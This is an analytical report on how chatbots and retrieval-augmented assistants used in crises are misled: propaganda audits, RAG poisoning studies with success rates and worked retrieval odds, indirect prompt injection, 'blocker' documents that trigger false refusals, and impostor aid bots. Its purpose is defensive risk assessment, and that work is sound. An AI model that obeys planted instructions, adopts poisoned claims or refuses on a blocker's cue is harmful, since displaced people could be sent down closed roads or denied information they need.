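Since early 2025, researchers have repeatedly asked chatbots about false claims and counted the bad answers. The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. They tested the chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread since 2022. NewsGuard sells AI developers a product meant to prevent such answers, which is a reason to examine its method closely, but not to dismiss the result.

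A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found chatbots supporting false claims far less often. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8% of answers, mostly with a warning that the claim was disputed or unverified. Only four answers cited such a link to support a false claim.

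Both teams studied the same network in the same spring, and five of Alyukov and colleagues' 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, not publishing the full set, and counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. NewsGuard also tested more chatbots, including several smaller ones. The 5% figure is based on 416 answers from four chatbots, with each of the 13 questions asked 32 times. That is enough to give a good picture of how those chatbots handle the 13 claims, but it is a poor guide to how they handle propaganda in general.

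The choice of question had an even larger effect in an audit by the Armenian news outlet CivilNet. Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026), in *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, tested the free versions of four chatbots on seven false narratives in Armenian, Russian and English, collecting 504 answers. Neutral questions produced direct propaganda 7.2% of the time and questions with a false premise 4.2%, perhaps because models answer obviously loaded questions more cautiously. When the team asked the chatbots to argue for the narrative as an analyst, the figure rose to 53.3%, but a user who makes that request wants propaganda and is not being deceived by it.

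The 7.2% average combines two very different results. When asked neutral questions about one narrative, that international celebrities had criticised Armenia's prime minister, the chatbots gave bad answers in 11 of 24 attempts, or 46%. On the other six narratives together, they failed once in 144 attempts. A chatbot can therefore be almost always right on most subjects and wrong nearly half the time on another, and users cannot tell from its tone which kind of subject they are asking about.

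Planted material also may not have caused the 11 errors. The campaign used doctored videos of two rock musicians, Dave Mustaine and Dani Filth. The wrong answers that CivilNet quotes name other people, such as the singer Serj Tankian, and CivilNet could find no such criticism from them. The models may have absorbed the general story and generated false details, or they may have produced the answers without it because it is plausible that some famous person complained about a prime minister.

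The language of a question affects chatbots' answers in some audits and hardly at all in others. *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* (Samokhodskyi, 2026) reports a January 2026 study in which the Policy Genome project asked six chatbots seven questions about the war in Ukraine. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered correctly 86% to 95% of the time and never endorsed propaganda outright, though they sometimes presented a settled fact as a matter of perspective. The Chinese model DeepSeek made no errors in English or Ukrainian but used Kremlin terms in 29% of its Russian answers. Alice, from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers.

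With only seven questions, 29% means two answers and 86% means six. Alice's result also has little to do with filling the web. Samokhodskyi filmed Alice writing a truthful reply about the massacre of civilians in Bucha and then replacing it with a refusal, which suggests that the company had added a control. Publishing more reliable information will not fix this problem for refugees who use Alice.

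Other tests support the idea that state-dominated media in a language affects chatbots' answers in that language. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Maristany de las Casas's *Talking points* (2025) reports a test by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group on extremism and disinformation, in which 18% of 300 answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. Results differed little between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. The two findings are compatible because all five languages have large independent media. Displaced people often ask questions in languages with much less independent media.

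The most alarming figures come from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses disinformation risk on news sites. Researchers looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets had not covered, then wrote questions about them. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128.

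An answer counts as repeating a claim even if it names Russia's defence ministry as the source and adds that nobody has confirmed the claim. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's presented it as true. As a share of all answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral, which is a fairer comparison with the 5% that Alyukov and colleagues found. Both figures are still several times higher, as one would expect when every question concerns a data void.

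The results of two more audits fall in between. The British think tank Demos tested five companies' models on 50 claims from a fake human rights group founded by the late Wagner leader Yevgeny Prigozhin. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, reports that 16.6% of answers treated the group's claims as legitimate or endorsed them, while 52% rejected or debunked them. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested a retired model available only to software developers. That objection is reasonable for members of the public, but aid agencies also build their assistants on developer versions, and an agency with a small budget may keep using an old, cheap model.

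*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR, is more reassuring. With NewsGuard's help, NPR asked six chatbots 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, and the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. NPR also ran the same questions through ordinary search engines, which most audits don't do, and found that the chatbots left false claims unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did worse than both the chatbots and the search results, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk the claims most of the time.

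| Audit | Questions | Systems tested | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, some broad and some obscure | 4 chatbots | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions on Ukraine in 5 languages | 4 chatbots | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
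| Samokhodskyi, January 2026 | 7 questions on well-documented facts | 6 chatbots | Endorsing propaganda | 0% for four Western chatbots, 86% for Alice in Russian |
| NPR, July 2026 | 30 questions on 15 recent falsehoods | 6 chatbots | Failing to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
| Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | 50 claims from a fake rights group | 5 companies' models | Treating the claim as legitimate or endorsing it | 16.6% |
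| Hovhannisyan and colleagues, September 2026 | 7 narratives about Armenia | 4 free chatbots | Direct propaganda | 7.2% on neutral questions |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims with no mainstream coverage | 2 models | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |

The last column does not show that chatbots improved sharply in 2025 and got much worse in the autumn of 2026, because no two rows use the same questions, systems and definition of a bad answer. Those choices can change the result by more than any likely change in the technology. Measuring a trend would require repeating one test unchanged, and even then the results would be hard to interpret. Old falsehoods attract fact-checks over time, so a chatbot could do better on them without becoming more resistant to new ones.

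NewsGuard audits chatbots regularly but changes the claims it tests to keep up with the news. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The drop from 33% in March 2025 does not show that chatbots improved, because the later test used ten claims on controversial news topics instead of 15 from the Pravda network.

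### Grooming or data voids?

The main dispute is why chatbots repeat these claims. Alyukov and colleagues contrast two explanations. One is that Russian operators have groomed the models by flooding the web, and the other is that chatbots use whatever they find when they run into a data void.

They support the second explanation with the pattern of Pravda links. If flooding worked, they argue, such links should appear in answers to many kinds of questions. But all 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered, and questions about widely debunked claims produced none. They conclude that the remedy is more reliable reporting on neglected subjects, and that exaggerating Russian influence is also risky, since Kremlin contractors like to exaggerate it too.

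Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, accepts that voids matter but sees them as the way grooming works. The best example is the story of Jepp Hansen, an invented Danish F-16 pilot. After a Russian strike on Kryvyi Rih, Ukraine, in January 2025, Russian state media claimed that Hansen had died there while training Ukrainian forces. Nobody had written about such a pilot before, so the false reports were nearly all there was to find. Whoever invented him had created the void and filled it at the same time, and several chatbots repeated the story as fact.

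Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target voids, but doubt that Pravda does. The network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, including stories that Western media cover heavily, whereas an operator looking for voids would concentrate on obscure subjects. This is a fair point about Pravda's methods, but automatic copying costs so little that an operator can fill voids without targeting them. If a network publishes 10,000 articles a day in dozens of languages, some will cover subjects that nobody else has written about.

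A controlled experiment shows that both explanations can be true of the same answer. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 data voids, published one web page for each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, and in 42.3% when it was on a more visible site, meaning one that search engines had already found or that the researchers had submitted to them. Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the page included a warning. Asking sceptical questions helped only slightly.

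The chatbots in this experiment used the deliberately planted page because it filled a void, so no flood of pages was needed. The researchers assumed that something had already prompted the user to ask about the planted subject in roughly the attacker's words, so the 31% is not the chance that an ordinary question goes wrong. That assumption is often reasonable in a crisis. A rumour in a Telegram group that names a new "safe corridor" gives thousands of people a phrase to look up, and whoever started the rumour may have published the only page about it.

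The explanations do conflict over a stronger claim about grooming, that a large volume of propaganda can override good reporting. The audits give that claim little support. When NPR asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise. NewsGuard got similar results on the Bucha massacre from every chatbot except DeepSeek, which repeated China's official position. Grooming through training data remains possible but largely untested, and it could matter more in languages where state media supply much of the available text.

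Developers can block Pravda's sites, but that does not fill the void of reliable information. NewsGuard's May 2025 audit found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian false claims, citing other unreliable sites instead. In GDI's small trial, an exclusion list removed the listed sites but did not clearly change how often answers agreed with the claims. Publishing accurate information to fill the void seems more promising. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. However, that can take months, which is too slow for someone who has to decide today whether to use a road.

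### Who holds Volnoye?

In GDI's best example, the researchers asked both models whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine's Dnipropetrovsk region. On 19 July 2026, Russian state media reported a defence ministry announcement that Russian troops had "liberated" it. According to GDI, this had not happened, and mainstream outlets did not cover the announcement.

They put the question to Mistral eight times, and the wording of the answer changed each time. The answers fell into four types:

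- In one, Mistral found no evidence of a takeover and noted that the Institute for the Study of War, an American group that tracks the front line, did not list Volnoye among recently captured settlements.
- Another reported the Russian claim, warned that Moscow sometimes exaggerates its gains and suggested where to check.
- A third attributed the claim to the ministry without any comment on whether it was true.
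- The last stated as fact that Russia had taken the village, and added that there was no sign of Ukrainian forces retaking it.

Suppose a woman in Dnipro wants to fetch her father from Volnoye. If she gets the last answer, she may decide that she cannot reach him and leave him near the front line. Her father, asking the same question, might conclude that it is too late to leave. Conversely, a false claim that Ukraine still held a village it had lost could send her to a Russian checkpoint. She will probably ask only once, so she will not learn that a second attempt might have given a different answer. If her brother also asks, they may argue over which answer to believe.

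Claude gave a better answer. It attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, gave the date of the report, and said that every report it could find came from Russian state media and that it had found no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as repeating the claim, although it says that repeating a claim with its source and context is not a problem in itself. For the woman in Dnipro, Claude's answer is close to the best available, because she learns from it that the situation is disputed and that she needs to ask somebody closer to the village.

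Dates in chatbot answers deserve more attention than they usually get in political audits. Mistral's worst answer began "As of August 2026", although the Russian announcement that Claude found was from July. If Mistral's answer was based on the same announcement, it presented a weeks-old claim as current. That would be dangerous near a moving front line even if the claim had been true in July.

The village's name may also have affected the search results. Volnoye is the Russian form, and a Ukrainian source would normally use Vilne, so a question with the Russian spelling is likely to match Russian reports more closely. Guerra and colleagues describe a related tactic in which propagandists exploit the fact that two terms for the same thing lead to different sets of pages. Here nobody needed to plan it, because the two sides in the war already use different names for the same places. Displaced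 people who grew up speaking Russian may well type the Russian name.

The ministry need not have had chatbots in mind. Armies announced false victories long before chatbots existed, but those announcements can now also reach readers through a chatbot's answers. Li and colleagues tested this with territorial disputes. They gave models state media articles from different countries, then asked which country the territory belonged to. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media the model had received. The effect was strongest with articles in English, which governments mostly write for foreigners.

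### Political claims and survival questions

The Volnoye question is unusual among those tested because a traveller might need the answer. Most of the audits concern political claims, such as who started the war, whether a president bought a villa, or which celebrities dislike a prime minister. None of the audits described here systematically tested questions about shelters, border crossings, medicines or registration for aid, so their percentages should not be used to estimate how often a chatbot would give a displaced person dangerous advice.

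ISD came closest, since one of its five topics was Ukrainian refugees in Europe. Questions on this topic drew the fewest citations of Russian state sources, about half as many as questions about peace talks. But the neutral version asked how European states support refugees, which governments and charities have covered at length. Far fewer pages would address a question about which school in a particular town has beds tonight.

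Chatbots may do worse on survival questions than on political ones, because survival questions concern small places and recent events, and people may ask them in languages with little independent reporting. Fact-checkers also tend to investigate a viral lie about a president before a false notice about a bus. Guerra and colleagues tested five kinds of void, including breaking news, where people start searching before reliable reports exist.

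However, the networks that fill the web mostly copy political news, which rarely answers practical questions. The false evacuation notices described earlier spread through Telegram and Facebook, where they could reach frightened people within minutes. Chatbots may not be able to search those posts. The Pravda network can publish 10,000 articles a day, but there is no public evidence that its operators have tried to fill the web with false directions to shelters.

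## How can a few planted documents corrupt a retrieval system?

Networks like Pravda publish thousands of articles a day, but an attacker who wants to change one answer needs far less material. Researchers have changed a RAG system's answer to a chosen question by adding five short texts to a collection of millions, and more recently by adding just one. But in these experiments, the researchers put the texts into the collection themselves. Getting a false document into an aid agency's library is a separate and probably harder problem.

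### Two conditions for a planted document

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted document must meet. The search must return the document when somebody asks the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must then give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

The system scores each text in the knowledge base by how closely its embedding matches the question's, then passes the k highest-scoring texts to the model. This is called top-k selection. In most of these experiments k is 5, so the model never receives the sixth-ranked text, and that text cannot affect the answer, whether or not it is true.

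Zou and colleagues tested each condition separately on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions with a collection of Wikipedia passages. Texts that matched the question but made no claim always reached the top five search results, but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but weren't tailored to the search reached the top five about half the time and produced the attacker's answer to 69% of questions. Texts that met both conditions succeeded 97% of the time.

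On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that need facts from more than one article, tailoring made almost no difference. The untailored false texts reached the top five search results 99% of the time and changed every answer. A plainly written false notice about a road may therefore do as much damage as one written by a specialist.

### A worked example

Suppose the man asking about the road north uses a system with k = 5. Its knowledge base holds 50 documents about the road, 45 genuine and five planted. All of them match the question equally well, so the system in effect picks five at random. There are 2,118,760 ways to pick five documents from 50. Planted documents form a majority in 10,126 of them: 9,900 with three planted documents, 225 with four and one with all five. The chance of a planted majority is about 0.5%.

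If there are only six documents about the road, one honest and five planted, and the system retrieves five of them, at least four of those five will be planted.

But an attacker does not need to plant most of the texts the model receives. Zou and colleagues varied how many of the five texts were planted, and with only one, the model gave the attacker's answer to 48% of the test questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The table compares their results with the probabilities from the example.

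| Planted documents among the five | Chance with 45 honest documents | Chance with one honest document | How often the model gave the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.7% | 0% | not applicable |
| 1 | 35.2% | 0% | 48% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 0% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0% | 84% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 83.3% | 90% |
| 5 | under 0.001% | 16.7% | 100% |

If we multiply each chance by the matching success rate and add the results, the system gives a false answer about 22% of the time with 45 honest documents and 92% of the time with one honest document. The success rates come from trivia questions and an old Google model, PaLM 2, so we can't assume they hold for questions about a real road. But the calculation shows that the risk can be substantial even when honest documents outnumber planted ones nine to one.

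Real attackers do better than chance because they can write a document to match the question they expect people to ask. On the Natural Questions benchmark, 96% of the planted texts ranked in the top five, ahead of 2.7 million others. Even 45 genuine documents offer little protection if they all rank below the top five.

In a data void, an attacker hardly needs to worry about ranking because the planted document has almost no competition. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI agents that do computer security work, found that Claude, GPT-5.3 and Gemini all adopted the planted document's claim when that document was the only source.

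### Five texts among millions

Zou and colleagues presented PoisonedRAG at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. Their main experiments used three public collections: Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million texts from Wikipedia; HotpotQA, with about 5.2 million, also from Wikipedia; and MS-MARCO, with about 8.8 million from the web. For each collection, they took 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer to each and planted five texts per question. The simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the system.

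PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of Natural Questions, 99% of HotpotQA questions and 91% of MS-MARCO questions. Across eight models, the rate was at least 88%. In another test, on 21 million Wikipedia passages, it was between 94% and 100%.

These results are less surprising than the size of the collections suggests. A system that passes five texts to the model ignores the millions of others, so the outcome depends on how many good texts compete for those five places. Many of the test questions seem to have very few. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept only the passages that Natural Questions marks as relevant to 100 of its questions. This left between 115 and 127 passages, or little more than one per question. The benchmark is therefore closer to the example with one honest document than to the one with 45.

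The way researchers count successful attacks can also exaggerate the harm. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply. In one case, the automatic count recorded a success even though GPT-4 wrote that John Williams composed *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe, but that in reality Andrew Lloyd Webber did. When the researchers checked the replies by hand, the attack's success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, also distinguish mentioning a false answer from endorsing it, and find that the choice of measure can change which defence looks best.

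Planted texts can corrupt answers even when a system reads many other documents alongside them. Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with 50 documents retrieved per question, so the five planted texts could make up at most a tenth of them. The attacker's answer still appeared in 64% to 87% of replies, and the share of correct answers fell from 74–82% to 13–33%. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and a current one might weigh 50 documents more sensibly.

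Retrieving more documents can backfire. It lets in more genuine documents, if there are any, but it can also let in a planted one that would otherwise have ranked too low. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and colleagues, 2026) compared 432 configurations and found that raising k, the number of passages retrieved, from 2 to 5 increased the chance of a planted passage reaching the model by about nine percentage points.

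### One planted document

An attacker may be able to plant one document in a library but not five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more planted texts than texts with the correct answer, and proposes an attack that needs only one document. The 48% success rate for one planted text among five is compatible with its claim about PoisonedRAG, because the other four may not have contained the correct answer.

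ToxicRAG is a more recent single-document attack. When Lu and colleagues tested it on 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, the models gave the attacker's answer 61% to 91% of the time. PoisonedRAG succeeded only 22% to 46% of the time when limited to one document per question.

The ToxicRAG experiments were much easier for the attacker than "one document" suggests. The researchers added all 100 planted documents to the same index, so nearly half of the indexed texts on Natural Questions were planted. The attack succeeded least often on MS-MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages, at 61% to 63%. The four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single run. Lu and colleagues acknowledge these limits and warn against treating their results as measurements on the full collections.

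Larger models are also vulnerable. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) ran five single-document attacks against eight models, using only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5 29% to 91% of the time, depending on the attack and the dataset. The range was 40% to 99% for GPT-5.2 but 25% to 67% for the older GPT-4o, so an agency cannot assume that upgrading its model will make it safer.

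A model's developer may matter as much as its age. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a benchmark of 13 attacks in which systems built on Claude resisted markedly better than others. But *Semantic Chameleon* (2026), which tested 15 attack scenarios that relied on pairs of planted documents, found that nine succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with seven against GPT-5.3 and 14 against Llama 4. Only one of the 15 led Claude to produce unsafe content, so here too the result depends on what a study counts as success.

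Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, caution that success rates from different papers cannot be ranked, because the attackers in each paper have different knowledge, access and numbers of documents. Across the experiments, a false document that reaches the model still changes the answer often enough that an operator should plan for it.

### Hidden instructions and other attacks

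Xu and colleagues reviewed 135 works and sorted attacks into four classes by where the attacker first intervenes:

- Knowledge poisoning puts false or malicious material into the collection before anyone searches it. This class accounts for 42 of the 64 attack papers.
- Retrieval manipulation changes the query, the ranking or the search software so that the wrong documents come up (five papers).
- Exploitation of retrieved context uses a document to give the model instructions (one paper, although several of the poisoning papers do this too).
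- Knowledge extraction gets the system to reveal private material from its collection (16 papers). An assistant with access to refugees' case files would be exposed to this, while one that holds only public advice has little to lose.

Only four of the 56 defence papers focus on the knowledge base, where most of the attacks begin. Most defence research is about limiting the effect of a bad document that is already there.

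A planted document can contain false statements about the world, such as a claim that the road north is open when it is closed. It can also contain hidden instructions to the model, such as an order to recommend one road whatever the other documents contain. Security researchers call this second technique indirect prompt injection.

Detection software can look for planted instructions because they look out of place in a notice about a road. A false notice that the road is open lacks this clue because it has the same form as a true one. But a human reviewer reading the page on a screen may miss a hidden instruction. Xu and colleagues list a toolkit that hides text at the stage where software loads a document.

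The results in *DenialRAG* suggest that a model that resists one kind of attack can still be vulnerable to another. Instruction-style attacks succeeded 91% to 99% of the time against GPT-5.2 but only 53% to 57% of the time against GPT-5.5. False facts presented as newer information still succeeded against GPT-5.5 69% to 91% of the time. This weakness is a particular problem for a crisis assistant because true documents in a war also contradict yesterday's, and a model that distrusted every update would send people down roads that had closed overnight.

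Some attackers may want the assistant to stop answering. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that a single "blocker" document can make a RAG system decline a question, apparently because it lacks the information or because an answer would be unsafe. Staff could easily mistake this for responsible caution. If an assistant suddenly stops answering questions about one evacuation route, someone should check which documents it is retrieving.

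### Ways into a knowledge base

Zou and colleagues suggest that attackers could edit Wikipedia, publish false news, set up malicious websites or act as insiders. Zhurekbay and colleagues add material imported from third parties to this list. There is no confirmed case of these routes being used against a humanitarian assistant, so it is an inference that they apply to one.

Open web search is the easiest route for an attacker. Some operators may let an assistant search the web when its own library has no answer. The attacker then only needs to publish a page, because the assistant will search the web when it has no approved article to contradict that page. Limiting the search to well-known sites gives less protection than it seems to if the public can edit them. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

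Attackers can also plant documents through partner feeds, which are less visible. Aid agencies may share lists of clinics, shelters and opening hours, and software can import them without anyone reading each entry. The attacker can target whichever partner has the weakest security. The false air-raid alerts in Ukraine spread in much the same way.

A hacked partner website has a similar effect if the assistant copies its pages, as the Turkish prototype did. The false text enters the assistant's knowledge base at the next scheduled copy and stays there until the software copies the page again after the partner has repaired it. An agency that copies pages once a week could repeat a false notice for days after the partner had deleted it.

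An attacker can plant false information without breaking into a system that accepts public reports. A service that invites residents to report blocked roads or full shelters has to accept statements from strangers, some of which may be false. Requiring two matching reports filters out a single false one, but a person with two phones can submit both.

Insiders already have permission to add documents. In a conflict, an armed group could force a loyal employee to plant one by threatening family members who live in a town it controls. Someone who stole the employee's password would have the same access, and the system's records would show the employee's name in both cases.

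### Would this work against an aid agency's library?

A laboratory success rate is the chance of a wrong answer once a planted document is in the collection. The risk to an aid agency is that rate multiplied by the chance of the document getting in, which no study here measures. Suppose staff review every new document and catch 95% of the planted ones. An attacker who submits one document has a 5% chance of getting it through, but submitting 20, each with the same independent chance, raises the chance of getting at least one through to 64%. Review therefore works much better if staff also notice where the rejected documents came from.

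Some claims are also easier to review than others. Any UNHCR employee can reject a page that advertises resettlement places for sale, but to check a notice that a road reopened this morning, the reviewer has to telephone somebody. If there is no time to call, staff must either publish the notice unchecked or hold back information that people need.

A small library is not necessarily safer than a large one once an attacker has planted a document in it. Good editors tend to keep one article per subject, because duplicates go out of date at different times. A planted document then competes with only one genuine article, as in the worked example. When Pereira and colleagues added a second, clean copy of the collection, attack success fell by about four percentage points on average, a small benefit given that staff would have to keep the second copy current too.

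The laboratory attackers also knew the exact question in advance. A real attacker could plausibly predict it in a crisis, since thousands of people in one town will ask whether the same road is open. Some attacks don't require knowing the question. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of the 64 attack papers as targeting unknown future questions or records the attacker has not yet seen.

Two features of crisis assistants could make them easier to mislead than the systems in the experiments. The models in the experiments had often learned the correct answer in training, which may have helped them resist, but no model can learn in training whether a road is open this afternoon. Crisis assistants may also be instructed to answer only from the knowledge base, as Signpost's was. That rule sensibly guards against invented answers, but it also requires the model to rely on whatever the knowledge base contains,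 including a planted document.

Other practical details favour the defender. Real systems often split long documents into pieces before indexing them. *Confundo* (2026) finds that this weakens earlier attacks by separating parts of the planted text, although its own attack is designed to cope with splitting. Pereira and colleagues found that searching by embeddings instead of keywords reduced attack success by about seven percentage points.

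The web pages that Guerra and colleagues planted reached fewer than a third of chatbot answers, far below the laboratory's 97%. This is probably in part because a real search engine misses some pages. A purpose-built assistant searches a much smaller collection, so it would probably find a planted document more easily if that document got past review.

Language is the largest gap in the evidence. The Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO datasets are all in English, while a crisis assistant may hold articles in Arabic, Somali and Sorani Kurdish. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that some systems performed much worse when their collections included more than two languages, because documents in different languages contained conflicting claims, even though nobody had planted them.

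An attacker could exploit this by targeting the language with the fewest articles and reviewers. If a woman asks about a border crossing in Somali and the search favours Somali text, it may find only the planted page, even when there are twenty accurate articles in English. Someone who tests the assistant in English would get the right answer. If the woman complains, staff may well assume that a translation is out of date, because that is the usual cause of such differences.

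## How do impostors copy trusted channels and bots?

An impostor doesn't have to get a planted document past reviewers, make it rank well in a search or use it to change a model's answer, because the victim's question never reaches the real service.

Most documented impostors use scripted bots, social media accounts, cloned websites or text messages. The same methods would also work for impersonating AI assistants, because people reach assistants through the same apps and recognise them by name and picture.

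### From a copied logo to a stolen card number

An impostor starts by copying a name, a logo and a description. UNN's *DIU warns of fake Telegram bots imitating Ukrainian intelligence bot* reports that Ukraine's military intelligence agency (DIU) found at least eight copies of its Main Intelligence Bot, which collects information about Russian troops from people in occupied territory. Some of the copies had extra or misspelt words in their names. One replaced the last letter of "official" with a capital "I", which looks the same as a small "l" in many typefaces.

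Impostors can reach people by forging the sender name on a text message. In Israel in early 2026, attackers sent texts that appeared to come from the Home Front Command, the army branch that issues rocket warnings. According to SecurityBrief's *Fake Red Alert app used in Android spyware smishing* (2026), the texts urged people to install an "update" to the Command's warning app after a supposed malfunction. Phones often group texts by sender name, so a forged message can appear directly below genuine ones.

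Impostors can win trust by including genuine content. Infosecurity Magazine's *Israel* reports the security firm CloudSEK's finding that the fake warning app delivered real rocket alerts while copying the user's texts, contacts and location, so anyone who tested it by waiting for the next siren would have concluded that it worked. Silent Push's *Russian Intelligence Service-backed Campaigns Impersonate the CIA to Target Ukraine Sympathizers* describes a similar trick on a fake site for the Freedom of Russia Legion, a unit of Russians fighting for Ukraine. The site linked to the legion's real form for supporters, but its button for joining a combat unit led to a form that the impostors controlled.

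Finally, the impostor takes money or data, or gives harmful directions, as the fake Telegram group did when it told Africans in Ukraine to wear armbands. The cases below mostly involve data and money, but stolen data can also get people hurt. CloudSEK warned that location tracking during air raids could reveal where civilians were sheltering.

### Who was behind the Ukrainian copies?

The simplest of the Ukrainian frauds used the name of ACTED, a French charity that helps displaced people. Behind the News' *Telegram scammers impersonate the French humanitarian organization ACTED* describes how the fake bot worked. The bot promised users 5,700 hryvnias and asked about their age, social status, bank and any earlier aid. It then sent them to an outside form for their card number and three-digit security code.

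ACTED's real payment was 2,200 hryvnias, and the charity did not hand out aid through Telegram. Its real application was much longer and required passport details, children's birth certificates and bank account details, but no security code. People who trusted whichever application required less private information would have chosen the fake one.

In October 2023, the Ukrainian Red Cross discovered a fake Telegram channel impersonating it. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *URCS says Red Cross Ukraine Telegram channel in Russian is fake* (2023), the channel copied most of the society's news and translated it into Russian, while a bot of the same name collected personal data, including bank details. The real society published only in Ukrainian and English, so the fake channel gave Russian speakers news that the Red Cross did not offer in their language.

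Another bot offered to find missing soldiers. Ukrinform's *Warning issued over Russian Telegram bot masquerading as help* reports that the bot asked relatives for the soldier's full name, date of birth, photograph and unit, and how he had disappeared. A genuine search service would need much the same details, so the questions alone would not have shown that the bot was fake.

The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) has also warned about clones of "Burn the FSB-man", the bot it uses to counter Russian attempts to recruit Ukrainians for arson and sabotage. It did not say how many clones there were.

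Officials and journalists blamed different people for these copies, often without publishing much evidence:

| Copy | Who raised the alarm | Whom they blamed | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight copies of the Main Intelligence Bot | DIU | "The enemy" | A list of the bots, but nothing about who ran them |
| The same eight bots | Center for Strategic Communications, a Ukrainian government body | "Fraudsters" | Their appearance and apparent purpose |
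| Clones of "Burn the FSB-man" | SSU | "The enemy" | None |
| Bot for missing soldiers | Center for Countering Disinformation, another government body | Russia | The data it requested, with no technical evidence |
| Red Cross channel and bot | Ukrainian Red Cross | Nobody | Screenshots of both |
| ACTED bot | Behind the News, after complaints from readers | Scammers | The request for a card's security code |

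The second row comes from Detector Media's *Eight fake chats copying the official "Main Intelligence Bot"*, which adds that the operators could pass the data to hostile forces. The two accounts of the eight bots are therefore compatible, but neither establishes who made the bots. The motive in the ACTED case is clearer because a security code is useful mainly for stealing money.

Silent Push, a security firm, had better evidence about the fake sites it studied. They imitated the legion, another unit of Russian volunteers, the CIA and a Ukrainian hotline for Russian soldiers who want to surrender. Shared server addresses and a recurring name in the registration records tied the sites to one operator. To identify that operator, the firm had to rely on the choice of targets, the lack of an apparent financial motive and earlier reports of similar work by the FSB, Russia's security service. It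 concluded that the operator was probably Russian intelligence or somebody with similar aims, although the title of its report is more definite.

Who runs an impostor channel or bot matters to victims because it affects what they should do next. Someone who gave a card number to a thief needs to call the bank, while someone in an occupied town who reported a Russian column to a Russian-run bot may need to leave home that night. None of the Ukrainian warnings includes a count of either kind of victim.

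### Resettlement fraud in Lebanon

In July 2026, UNHCR warned refugees in Lebanon about people posing as staff of the agency or other aid organisations. According to UNHCR's *WARNING*, the scammers phoned refugees or contacted them through WhatsApp and social media, and promised resettlement in exchange for money or services. Some used the agency's logo, with invented success stories, photographs and testimonials.

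In a separate, undated message to refugees in Lebanon, UNHCR warned that impostors could expose them to exploitation or kidnapping for ransom, and asked them not to send their CVs to third parties. Both messages are good evidence that the fraud continues, but they don't show how common it is because neither describes a particular victim or gives the number of people who have lost money.

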